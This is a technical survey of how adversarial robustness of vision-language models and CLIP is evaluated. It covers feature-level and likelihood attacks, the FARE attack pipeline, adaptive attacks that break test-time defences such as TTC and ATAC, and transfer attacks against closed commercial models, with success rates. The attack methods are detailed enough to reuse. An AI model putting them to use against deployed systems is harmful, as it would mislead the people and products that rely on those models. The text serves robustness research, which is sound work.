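The evaluator has to decide which of the encoder's outputs to attack. CLIP's encoder cuts a 224-by-224 image into 256 patches and produces one vector per patch, plus a summary vector called the class token. CLIP classifies with the class token, but LLaVA's language model receives the patch vectors. Mei and colleagues derive that a disturbance aimed at the class token reaches the patch vectors at no more than about 3/√n of its size, where n is the number of patches, or less than a fifth for 256 patches. The derivation assumes that both attacks disturb their own targets equally,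 but their measurements also showed much larger changes in LLaVA's inputs when they attacked the patch vectors directly.

This matters for testing FARE, because its training aimed to keep the class token stable and left the patch vectors out of the loss. An attack on the class token uses the same objective as that training. If the attack fails, the training worked, but the patch vectors that LLaVA uses may still have changed.

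The distance measures have weaknesses too. Mei and colleagues prefer cosine similarity to squared ℓ2 distance because an ℓ2 attack may concentrate on a few dimensions that have little effect on the projector's output. However, cosine similarity does not account for vector length, and Schlarmann and colleagues point out that generative VLMs use the vectors without normalising them.

All feature losses reward movement in the features, whether or not the answer depends on it. For a linear projector, Mei and colleagues prove that moving the patch vectors by Δ moves the language model's input by at least σΔ, where σ is the projector's smallest singular value, the least it stretches any direction. But a changed input can still produce the same answer, and LLaVA-1.5's projector isn't linear. Adding a feature attack to an evaluation takes little extra compute, but a model that withstands it may still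 fail under an attack on the answer itself.

### AutoAttack and what carries over to text

Croce and Hein combined four attacks in a package called AutoAttack because every loss misses some adversarial examples. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

| Attack | How it searches | With generated text |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Lowers the probability of the right class | Works with the likelihood of a reference answer |
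| APGD with targeted DLR | Pushes a chosen wrong class above the right one, for nine wrong classes in turn | Lacks a fixed list of classes; chosen wrong answers can take their place |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the class | Needs a smooth boundary between right and wrong answers |
| Square Attack | Changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, without gradients | Works in principle, but needs the model's output for every trial |

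When a question has fixed options, the model's scores for those options can serve as class scores, so most of the attacks in the package can be used. When the model answers in free text, only the first attack can be used with little change.

Square Attack would be the most useful addition because it works when gradients are misleading. It could also lower CIDEr directly, without a substitute loss. Its usual limit is 5,000 trials per image, so a test on 500 images would need up to 2.5 million generated captions. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models with Architecture and Prompt Design*, consider such attacks impractical to adapt because they were designed for classification. The number of captions is a good reason not to run Square Attack on every image, but an evaluator could still try it on a few dozen that withstood every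 other attack.

Even for classification, papers often run only some of AutoAttack's four attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues used the two APGD attacks, with 100 iterations each, on 1,000 images per dataset. This leaves out Square Attack, the only one of the four that doesn't depend on gradients, so readers should check which attacks a paper ran.

### The FARE pipeline

For generative VLMs, Schlarmann and colleagues built a sequence of attacks that spends most of its computing time on the images that are hardest to break. For captions, it works as follows:

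1. Attack every image at half precision with 100 iterations of APGD, using one of its five human captions as the reference.
2. Compute the CIDEr score of each new caption. Stop attacking an image once its score is below 10 on COCO or below 2 on Flickr30k.
3. Repeat both steps with the other four captions on the images that remain.
4. Attack the survivors at single precision (32 bits), using the caption that did the most damage and starting from the altered image it produced.

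For question answering, the attack uses the five most frequent of the ten annotators' answers as references and stops only when the score reaches zero. The pipeline then adds targeted attacks at single precision that try to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word", though on TextVQA the "Maybe" attack alone was enough.

The CIDEr thresholds save time but leave the score slightly too high. On COCO, the threshold of 10 is about 9% of LLaVA's normal score. An image that is no longer attacked after scoring 9 might have reached 0 if the attacks had continued. This hardly affects a comparison between models scoring 40 and 20, but a difference between two nearly broken models scoring 3 and 1 means very little.

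Half precision can weaken an attack by rounding the image as well as the gradient. For pixel values between 0.5 and 1, the standard 16-bit format has steps of about an eighth of a brightness level, which is fine enough for most attacks. The bfloat16 format, common in language models, has steps of about one level in that range, so smaller updates can be lost. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the image and its updates at 32 bits and running only the model at 16. They should also compute the final score at the precision the model's users run, because rounding can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable.

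### One attack or several?

In the OpenFlamingo test described earlier, the pipeline cut the average running time from over five hours to 40 minutes. It also gave lower scores in every setting than the attack Schlarmann and Hein used in 2023, which was a single run at single precision.

| Encoder and dataset | ε | Single attack | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, COCO | 4/255 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
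| FARE, COCO | 2/255 | 67.9 | 30.4 |
| FARE, COCO | 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| Original CLIP, VQAv2 | 4/255 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| FARE, VQAv2 | 2/255 | 38.0 | 26.3 |
| FARE, VQAv2 | 4/255 | 29.8 | 21.4 |

OpenFlamingo with FARE scores 74.1 on COCO without an attack. Under the single attack at 4/255, it appears to keep about 75% of that score, but the pipeline shows that it keeps at most about 29%. Switching from the single attack to the pipeline lowers the undefended model's score by only 1.8 points, because the single attack had already brought it close to zero. A weak attack thus exaggerates the benefit of the defence. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the extra captions, the restarts and the targeted answers, so it doesn't show which of them other evaluators could leave out.

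In 2026, Malik and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with LLaVA at ε = 8/255, on 500 images per dataset. Their single attack is weaker than the one from 2023 because it runs at half precision, with 100 iterations and one reference answer. Their ensemble uses several references and finishes at single precision. ViT-B/16 is an encoder trained on attacked ImageNet images. Each pair of numbers gives the single attack's result first and the ensemble's second.

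| Image encoder | COCO (CIDEr) | OKVQA (%) | VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 6.34 / 1.63 | 8.12 / 0 | 26.34 / 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.34 / 11.34 | 23.48 / 8.23 | 25.66 / 13.18 |
| Sim-CLIP | 38.06 / 14.96 | 22.96 / 12.80 | 36.14 / 21.76 |
| FARE | 48.55 / 17.91 | 22.92 / 8.08 | 35.72 / 19.12 |

Averaged over four question sets, undefended CLIP has an accuracy of 12.48% under the single attack and 0% under the ensemble. Its single-attack accuracy of 26.34% on VQAv2 is especially misleading, because it is higher than that of the adversarially trained ViT-B/16. Under the ensemble, ViT-B/16 still answers 13.18% of questions correctly, while CLIP answers none.

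On OKVQA, ViT-B/16 leads Sim-CLIP by 0.5 points under the single attack and trails it by 4.6 under the ensemble. This reversal is less certain because ViT-B/16's published averages do not match its scores. Malik and colleagues report an average of 10.12% on the four question sets under the ensemble, but the four scores average 8.97%. Replacing ViT-B/16's OKVQA score with Sim-CLIP's, 12.80%, gives the published average, and the same substitution explains the average under the single attack. Either the averages or the OKVQA entries probably contain an error, and if the entries are wrong, the two encoders may be tied on OKVQA.

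A weak attack can also make an improvement look smaller. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked images, starting from the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, average question-answering accuracy rose by 1.5 points under the single attack (from 32.5% to 34.0%) and by 4.3 points under the ensemble (from 25.9% to 30.2%). Someone who saw only the first result might have decided that the training wasn't worthwhile.

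### Scores that rise with the budget

An evaluator can sometimes detect a weak attack with a monotonicity check, which looks for scores that rise with the budget. Under the single attack, undefended CLIP's TextVQA accuracy rose from 6.2% at 4/255 to 6.52% at 8/255. The difference is fewer than two correct answers out of 500, and chance could easily explain it if Malik and colleagues drew new images for each budget. But similar rises occur elsewhere in their results. For a version of LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder and a fully retrained language model, VQAv2 accuracy was 34.72% at 2/255, 34.80% at 4/255 and 33.82% at 8/255. Even without the small rise, a curve this flat would be suspicious for an undefended model, because quadrupling the budget had almost no effect.

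An attack can pass this check and still overestimate the model's robustness. In the main experiment, CLIP's VQAv2 accuracy fell from 28.40% at 4/255 to 26.34% at 8/255, as it should, but the ensemble brought it to zero. The check is more sensitive when the evaluator applies it to each image, because the average can fall even when the model does better on many individual images at the larger budget.

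### Prompts that seemed to protect the model

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested whether a few extra words in the prompt could defend a model. They attacked COCO images at 8/255 with 100 iterations of APGD, using the ordinary prompt, which asks for a short caption. They showed the altered images to LLaVA-7B with different prompts. Without an attack, the model scores 119.0. The last column gives its score when they computed the attack using the changed prompt.

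| Text added before the request | Attack computed with the ordinary prompt | Attack computed with the changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | – |
| The image has been attacked | 54.1 | 14.6 |
| The image could have been attacked | 91.5 | 26.6 |
| A string of random characters | 94.6 | 28.2 |

A meaningless string worked slightly better than a warning, so the model's understanding of the warning can't be the main reason for the recovery. More likely, the attack had found images that misled the model only with one exact prompt. When the attack included the new text, most of the benefit disappeared, and on VQAv2 all of it did, though the changed questions had previously raised accuracy there from 26.7% to about 50%.

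Malik and colleagues re-tested the same kinds of prompt on the two captioning datasets, using their ensemble at 8/255. They found only marginal gains for LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, but models with robust encoders did benefit, so the added text may be useful alongside another defence. They also warn that an attacker who knows the added text could design a stronger attack. The large gains in the 2024 study, however, came mostly from the choice of attack.

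### Taking the worst result for each image

An evaluator who runs several attacks should keep the lowest score for each image and then average. With sᵢ(a) for the score of image i under attack a, this gives

(1/n) Σᵢ minₐ sᵢ(a) ≤ minₐ (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(a)

The right-hand side is the average score under the single best attack, and the left-hand side is lower whenever different attacks break different images. If two attacks each leave 40% of images unbroken, anywhere from 0% to 40% may survive both. Malik and colleagues tried two further attack methods on their best model and found results consistent with APGD's. They take this as a sign that the model's robustness isn't specific to one attack, but similar averages don't show whether the same images survived each time.

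When an evaluation uses only one attack, the choice of attack can determine which model looks more robust. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked two sizes of LLaVA at 8/255 on 1,000 OKVQA questions. Under APGD, the 13B model scored 23.13% and the 7B model 15.68%, so the 13B model seems more robust. Under plain PGD, the 13B model scored 15.65% and the 7B model 20.46%. Taking the lower score for each model leaves them tied at about 15.7%, and taking the worst result for each question could lower both scores further.

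Counting a question as broken if any attack produces a wrong answer can overstate the attacks' effect when the model picks its words at random. Suppose the model answers a question wrongly 10% of the time without any attack. After seven useless attacks, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Having the model always choose the most probable token avoids the problem. If the model has to sample, the evaluator can use one set of answers to select the worst image, then score that image on a new set.

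For a generative VLM, a sensible mix starts with the low-compute attack on the patch vectors, followed by likelihood attacks with several reference answers. Targeted attacks and a single-precision run can then focus on the images where the model still scores well. Trying different objectives is usually a better use of computing time than repeating the same one, because a second run can fail for the same reason as the first.

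## When must the attack be designed for the defence?

A string of random characters in the prompt protected LLaVA until Bhagwatkar and colleagues computed the attack with the string in place. They had computed their first attack images using the gradients of LLaVA without the string, then tested them on LLaVA with it. The same mistake can occur with any defence that adds a step around the model, such as a filter for the image, a correction to the image vector or a prompt that changes with each input. An attack designed with knowledge of that step is called an adaptive attack.

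If a defence adds a step D before the original model f, the deployed system is g(x) = f(D(x)). An attack on f finds images that make f fail. The score of g on these images is an upper bound on its true robust score, but the bound can be very loose because g may fail on quite different images. Defences that only retrain the encoder have no separate D, so ordinary PGD on the new weights already accounts for them.

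### How a defence can hide its gradients

Running PGD on g instead of f may not work, because some added steps mask the gradient. If D rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels, a small change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD doesn't move. A rule that corrects an image only if some measurement exceeds a threshold has the same effect.

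The standard answer is to run the real step forwards and use a smooth substitute for it when computing the gradient. If D changes the image only slightly, the attacker can treat it as if it changed nothing:

∇ₓ L(f(D(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), taken at u = D(x)

This gradient is inexact, but PGD uses only its sign for each pixel value, so the attack can work if enough of the signs are right.

Defences that add fresh noise or crop the image at random cause a different problem, because each gradient partly reflects one random draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over K draws:

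∇ ≈ (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(Dₖ(x)), y)

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value varies between draws with a standard deviation twice the size of its average. If the draws follow a normal distribution, a single draw has the right sign 69% of the time, and the average of 16 draws has the right sign 98% of the time. Each step of the attack then takes 16 times as much computation.

Some defences run gradient steps on every input, for example to adjust the image before classifying it. To compute the full gradient, the attacker has to differentiate through these inner steps, including the gradients they use. Memory use grows with the number of inner steps, and over many steps the computed gradient can vanish or explode. The attacker can instead differentiate through a single inner step, or recompute the defence's adjustment at every attack iteration and treat it as fixed when computing the gradient.

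A good gradient is of little use if the attack's objective ignores part of the defence. When a detector decides which images to correct, the attack must account for both the detector and the classifier, usually with a separate loss term for each.

### Defences that failed under closer testing

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image-classifier defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks using gradient approximation, EOT and similar methods broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

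The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues turned such experiences into sanity checks. Many small steps should lower accuracy at least as much as one large step, and an attack that uses the model's gradients should lower it at least as much as one that doesn't. An unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to chance, and accuracy shouldn't rise as the budget grows. If a result fails one of these checks, the attack is faulty, however robust the model really is.

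By 2020 many authors were testing their defences with attacks they called adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke all thirteen of the recently published defences they examined, although the original papers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. Each defence needed an attack aimed at its own weak point.

Croce and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested defences that run an optimisation while the model is in use. None clearly improved on models without this step, and some weakened the underlying model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences that protect language models against harmful requests and hidden instructions. They succeeded in over 90% of attempts against most of these defences.

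### A counterattack at test time

Test-time defences have become popular for CLIP because they need no training and leave its accuracy on clean images mostly intact. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed test-time counterattacks (TTC), which they describe as the first such defence for CLIP. It starts from the observation that weak random noise moves the vector of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. With φ for the image encoder and n for the noise, TTC measures

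τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

If τ is 0.2 or more, TTC treats the image as clean and classifies it with the noise still added. If τ is lower, TTC runs PGD on the image, within a budget of 4/255, to push the vector as far as possible from where it started. The defence doesn't have the correct label, so it relies on this push alone to undo the attack.

Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 datasets against ten steps of PGD. Their attacker knew CLIP's weights and gradients but not what the user does at test time. TTC raised average accuracy under attack from 2.7% to 39.2% at an attack budget of 1/255, and from 0.1% to 20.6% at 4/255. For the larger budget they increased the number of counterattack steps from two to five, which, as they acknowledge, is difficult in practice because a user would have to know the attacker's budget.

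They also cite Croce and colleagues' finding that adaptive attacks can get around test-time defences. They derive such an attack in their supplement, which differentiates through one step of the counterattack, but report no results for it.

### More accurate under attack than without

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, supplied the missing test, along with a defence of their own. ATAC makes five altered copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees either way, and compares their vectors with the original's. The copies of a clean image scatter in different directions. Those of an attacked image tend to shift the same way, because rotating or mirroring the picture disrupts the attack. If the average cosine between the single shifts and their mean exceeds 0.85, ATAC corrects the image's vector by seven times the mean shift. (The signs in the published formula would move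 the vector away from the altered copies, which doesn't fit the explanation, so anyone designing an attack should check the code.)

Averaged over 13 datasets, ATAC classified 80.9% of images correctly under ten steps of PGD at 4/255, but only 60.2% without any attack. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so the true robust accuracy is at most 60.2%, and the 80.9% figure is a large overestimate.

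The score also rose with the attack budget, which should not happen. It was 60.0% at 1/255, about 21 points lower than at 4/255. On six of the datasets, Su and Balogh also tried a budget of 127.5/255, which is enough to turn any picture uniform grey, and accuracy rose to 88.7%.

They recognised that such results are generally considered impossible and looked for the cause. Their explanation is that ordinary PGD pushes the vector straight away from the right class, so the direction of the push gives the right class away. ATAC estimates this direction and reverses it. To test the idea, they used attacks whose direction contains less information about the label:

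| Attack on CLIP at 4/255 | ATAC's accuracy, six datasets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 81.4% |
| PGD, stopped as soon as CLIP is wrong | 54.1% |
| PGD that only pushes the vector away from its clean value | 37.5% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.4% |

None of these attacks uses any knowledge of ATAC. Targeting a wrong class, which many attackers would do anyway, removed more than half of the measured robustness.

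### Two attacks built for the defences

Su and Balogh then designed two adaptive attacks. The first, Lure, is meant to trigger ATAC's correction and maximise the loss of the corrected result. The second, Avoid, is meant to fool plain CLIP while keeping the shifts too scattered to trigger the correction.

Both have to get past ATAC's threshold rule, which has no useful gradient. In the attack, a smooth curve replaces it:

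share of the correction applied = 1 / (1 + exp(−40(c − 0.85)))

where c is the average cosine. The share is 12% at c = 0.80, 50% at 0.85 and 88% at 0.90, so the attack can compute in which direction to move. The attacks also include all five altered copies in the gradient, in the manner of EOT.

The corresponding attacks on TTC average the detector's measurement over 40 draws of noise and simulate one step of the counterattack. The table gives accuracy in percent at an attack budget of 4/255.

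| Dataset | TTC, PGD | TTC, Lure | TTC, Avoid | ATAC, PGD | ATAC, Lure | ATAC, Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 86.3 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| Caltech256 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 90.9 | 15.8 | 47.5 |
| OxfordPets | 24.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 87.5 | 10.8 | 45.8 |
| StanfordCars | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 4.2 | 18.3 |
| EuroSAT | 13.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 66.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| DTD | 11.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 76.1 | 3.3 | 15.4 |
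| Average | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 76.7 | 7.2 | 24.3 |

Under Lure, each defence loses more than 90% of the robustness it showed under ordinary PGD. An evaluator who tested ATAC only with Avoid would have reported 24.3%, over three times the score under Lure. Su and Balogh think Avoid does worse because raising the loss pushes the altered copies in a common direction, which triggers the correction that Avoid is meant to evade.

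The ATAC paper describes the remaining 7.2% as nontrivial robustness in worst-case conditions, but its test is too weak to support that. Each attack had ten steps and the paper mentions no restarts, so there is no evidence that the attack had converged. The paper also presents it as an advantage that attacking ATAC took 0.65 seconds per image, 4.5 times as long as attacking TTC, but at that rate 1,000 steps would take only about a minute per image.

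The comparison between the defences is uncertain too. The appendix lists a counterattack budget of 2/255 for TTC in the adaptive test, whereas the ordinary PGD test used 4/255. If TTC did run at the lower budget, that change may explain part of its fall. All the adaptive results are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each dataset contributed about 240 images. That is enough to establish a fall from 77% to 7%, but not small differences between datasets.

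Adaptive testing also eliminates ATAC's lead over PMG-AFT, the most robust encoder in the paper that was trained on attacked images. Under ordinary PGD, PMG-AFT averages 7.6% on the same six datasets, about 69 points below ATAC. ATAC still classifies clean images far better than PMG-AFT.

### Why AutoAttack on CLIP doesn't help

AutoAttack is often added when PGD results are in doubt, but it can also overestimate robustness. Su and Balogh ran an extended version with six attacks, and ATAC scored 60.2% at 4/255 on a partly different set of six datasets. On CIFAR-100, ATAC scored 57.5% under AutoAttack but 5.8% under Lure, which is only ten steps of PGD with a suitable loss.

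The paper doesn't explicitly state which model it ran AutoAttack on, but the scores indicate that the attack almost certainly ran on CLIP alone. ATAC's clean accuracy on these datasets was 59.1%, slightly below its accuracy under AutoAttack. When AutoAttack runs on a complete system, images that the system already gets wrong count as broken, so the result can't exceed clean accuracy. Random variation can't explain the difference, because ATAC uses fixed rotations.

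AutoAttack's extra attacks add almost nothing on undefended CLIP, since PGD alone already reduces its accuracy to nearly 0%. How the defence responds to the images is still unknown, and an attack on CLIP alone uses no information about that response. A stronger attack on CLIP can even test the defence less rigorously. If it pushes the vector further in the usual direction, a defence that reverses that direction can counter it more easily.

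Running AutoAttack on the complete system would be an improvement. Its Square Attack component could then get past masked gradients, and the package has a version for randomised defences that averages gradients over several draws. AutoAttack would still lack loss terms for evading a detector, so it is best used in addition to an attack like Lure.

### The same protocol in 2026

Researchers have since continued to test defences without adapting the attack to them. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, compute every attack on the undefended model, before applying their defence. They say that TTC and four other defences, DOC, MAC, AOM and DefendCLIP, set this precedent.

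ReACT-CLIP adds weak and strong noise to each image and measures how much further the strong noise moves the image's vector. A larger relative increase leads to a stronger correction. Malik, Aremu and colleagues set the strength of the correction using Caltech256 images that they had attacked with ten steps of PGD at budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16/255. The main test uses the same attack at the same budgets, and Caltech256 is one of its 12 datasets. The defence is therefore fitted to the effects of the same attack used to test it.

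The table gives its accuracy on nine datasets under two further attacks.

| Attack on CLIP | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 64.59% | 58.99% | 63.67% | 63.37% | 64.25% |
| AutoAttack | 64.59% | 57.85% | 60.84% | 58.89% | 58.96% |

Malik, Aremu and colleagues present the stable scores as the main strength of their defence. But under PGD, an attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 16 levels (16/255) does almost no damage, and less than an attacker limited to one level, which fails the monotonicity check. They explain that weakly attacked images are harder to tell from clean ones, so the defence leaves some uncorrected. That is plausible, but it also suggests that a knowledgeable attacker would look for images that fool CLIP and still respond to noise as clean images do. The table doesn't show how many such images exist at 16/255.

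The protocol also attacks only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly, about two thirds of the total on the 12 datasets. The others go through the defence unattacked, and any it classifies correctly count towards robust accuracy.

*TAME* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a defence that adjusts CLIP's prompts separately for each image. It makes 255 cropped and mirrored copies of the image and keeps the 10% of all views on which CLIP is most confident. It then takes one optimisation step to make the averaged prediction more certain and the internal features more like those of reference images. The paper calls its threat model white-box, but the attacker alters the images before inference, and the attack formula includes only CLIP. The attack is therefore white-box for the original model but not for the prompt adjustment meant to protect it.

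TAME's main results suggest that AutoAttack did not target the complete test-time defences. AutoAttack is meant to be a harder test than PGD, and it was harder for prompts trained in advance, the best of which fell from 22.7% under PGD to 17.2% under AutoAttack. But all three defences that adapt at test time did better under AutoAttack. TAME rose from 51.6% to 54.1%, its predecessor TAPT from 48.1% to 53.8%, and a similar method, R-TPT, from 48.9% to 51.4%.

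Noise alone can look like a strong defence in such tests. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, found that weak noise moves the vectors of attacked images less than those of clean ones, which is the effect behind TTC, but that strong noise moves them much more. Random noise of up to 48/255, twelve times the attack's budget, restored much of CLIP's accuracy on attacked images but somewhat reduced its accuracy on clean ones. They therefore apply a defence only to images whose vectors move a lot under strong noise. At an attack budget of 4/255, this raised the average of clean and attacked accuracy from 63.0% to 66.6% for noise alone and from 65.7% to 71.4% for TTC.

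They also report that this difference between clean and attacked images largely disappears in encoders trained on attacked images. They conclude that standard attacks on ordinary CLIP move images into fragile regions, and that strong noise can easily move them out again. An attack that averages gradients over the noise (EOT) would look for images that still cause errors when noise is added, so it would tend to avoid those regions. But averaging deals only with the randomness. The loss also needs a term for the rule used to select which images to treat, so a test with EOT alone would still not be fully adaptive. Randomized smoothing also uses noise, but its certificate holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system. The noise defences for CLIP have no such guarantee.

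### Is an ignorant attacker realistic?

Defenders argue that CLIP's weights are public while the user's defence is private. Malik, Aremu and colleagues consider the practical case to be one where the attacker downloads the open model and computes an image without knowing what the user has added. The argument is strongest for attacks with no specific target. Someone who posts altered pictures on the web, hoping to mislead any system built on CLIP, can't tailor them to every product's preprocessing. A defence can also be useful without stopping the best attacker. If most altered images in circulation come from standard tools, a filter that neutralises them and takes little compute is worth having.

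The first objection is that a defence that depends on secrecy becomes less reliable as more people use it. Both TTC and ReACT-CLIP have public code, and an attacker who suspects that a product uses a test-time defence has only a few popular ones to consider. An attacker who can submit images and see the answers doesn't need to know which defence it is, because they can try different attacks and keep whatever works. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except its secret keys, since methods leak and are hard to replace.

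An evaluation that assumes the attacker doesn't know about the defence must still specify which attack is used. ATAC's accuracy ranged from 35.4% to 81.4% depending on the attack on plain CLIP. Without knowing about the defence, attackers can do better than ordinary PGD by targeting a particular wrong label or by stopping as soon as CLIP misclassifies the image. A fair test of this threat model would therefore include several objectives and all budgets up to the stated one, and keep the worst result for each image.

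A more practical reason for leaving out adaptive attacks is the compute they need. Su and Balogh found that R-TPT takes 916 seconds to process 1,000 images, about 250 times as long as plain CLIP. With TAME's 256 views per image, 100 attack steps would require at least 25,600 forward and backward passes for each image. But the test doesn't need thousands of images. Around 240 per dataset were enough to show that TTC and ATAC lose most of their robustness, and if a defence breaks on the first hundred images, no larger test is needed.

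A score against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is a transfer result, with plain CLIP as the surrogate, and a paper should label it that way. The ATAC paper can claim that the defended system correctly classified 80.9% of images altered by ten steps of PGD on public CLIP at 4/255. Calling this "robust accuracy at 4/255" would imply that no change within the budget does more damage, which Lure had already shown to be false.

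## What do transfer attacks show about closed models?

An evaluator testing a defence for CLIP can attack the whole system or transfer images computed on plain CLIP. Outsiders testing a closed commercial model usually have to rely on transfer. The provider returns answers but no weights or gradients, so they can't run PGD on the model. They could adjust an image over thousands of queries, but that costs money, and it's hard to tell from a text answer how close an attempt came.

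Most studies therefore compute each image on open models, called surrogates, and send only the finished image to the closed model. Anyone with an account can do the same, so a successful attack demonstrates a real weakness, though a failed one is much harder to interpret.

### From AttackVLM to the attacks of 2026

The usual procedure goes back to AttackVLM, which Yunqing Zhao and colleagues published in 2023. They chose a target caption, generated an image of it, and altered an unrelated picture until an open encoder gave it nearly the same vector as the generated image. They then gave the altered picture to other VLMs and measured how closely the answers matched the target caption. Matching the altered picture to the generated image worked better than matching it to the caption.

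With M surrogate encoders φ₁ … φ_M, a source picture x and a target picture t, the attack looks for the change δ that maximises

(1/M) Σₘ cos(φₘ(x + δ), φₘ(t)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Later attacks follow the same outline. M-Attack (Li and colleagues, 2025) compares random crops of the two pictures instead of whole pictures, and uses three CLIP encoders at once. It succeeded on GPT-4o in more than 90% of attempts. FOA-Attack, from the same year, also matches groups of patch vectors, which carry more local detail.

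Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that successive crops in M-Attack give almost unrelated gradients. Their M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over ten crops per iteration, adds pictures similar to the target, and uses a fourth encoder. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) present FRA-Attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It weakens the fine-grained part of the gradient, which they consider specific to the surrogate.

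*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents O-Attack, which matches features from several late layers instead of only the last one. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) have also extended their own FOA-Attack, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They vary the image's brightness and white balance during the attack, so that the result depends less on how one encoder responds to colour.

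Transfer attacks now usually use a budget of 16/255, 300 iterations and a group of three or four CLIP encoders. This budget is generous, since people whom Zhao and colleagues asked to look for altered pictures recognised 42% of those altered at 16/255. Many studies use only 100 pairs of source and target pictures. A judge model usually scores an attack by comparing the closed model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture, and counts a similarity above 0.3 or 0.5 as a success.

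### How much do budget and iterations matter?

Yuan and colleagues varied both settings for FRA-Attack. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 100 pairs per model and a similarity threshold of 0.5.

| Budget (300 iterations) | ASR | Iterations (at 16/255) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% | 50 | 29.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% | 100 | 48.7% |
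| 16/255 | 60.0% | 300 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% | 500 | 62.3% |

Transfer attacks on the closed models almost always failed at 4/255, the budget at which white-box attacks made undefended LLaVA print the attacker's exact text every time. Transfer success more than doubled between 8/255 and 16/255, whereas Xie and colleagues' transfer attack had gained hardly anything above 8/255, so the plateau they found was probably due to their attack.

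The attack's success rate levels off with more iterations. Going from 300 to 500 iterations added seven successes in 300 attempts, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the attack is close to converged. Their conclusion applies only to FRA-Attack with these surrogates, and a different attack could still do much better.

Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 at three budgets on newer models. They used a similarity threshold of 0.3, so only the shape of the curves, not the percentages, can be compared with the results above.

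| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash looks exactly as resistant as GPT-6.1 Sol at 4/255 but is 30 points worse at 16/255. The usual budget is too large to be informative for Grok 4.7, because the attack already succeeds almost every time at half that size.

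### Why a failed transfer is weak evidence

An evaluator can run both transfer and direct attacks on an open model and compare the results. Schlarmann and colleagues computed adversarial images on OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder and tested them on LLaVA with five different encoders. The table compares the resulting CIDEr scores on COCO with those from direct attacks on each model. All attacks use a budget of 4/255. The number after each defence is the perturbation budget used in its training.

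| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | Transferred images | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 115.9 | 31.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 108.8 | 40.9 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 102.5 | 30.3 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 35.3 |

The transferred images seem to have done no damage to the defended models. Their scores are slightly higher than without an attack, probably because the clean scores come from the full dataset and the attacked scores from only 500 images. But all four models lose at least 60% of their clean scores when attacked directly.

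The transfer test also ranks the defended encoders in the wrong order. Under direct attack, both encoders trained at 4/255 do better than both trained at 2/255, but the transfer test puts FARE trained at 2/255 first. Its ranking is the same as that of the clean scores, since a transfer attack that has no effect measures how well a model captions ordinary pictures.

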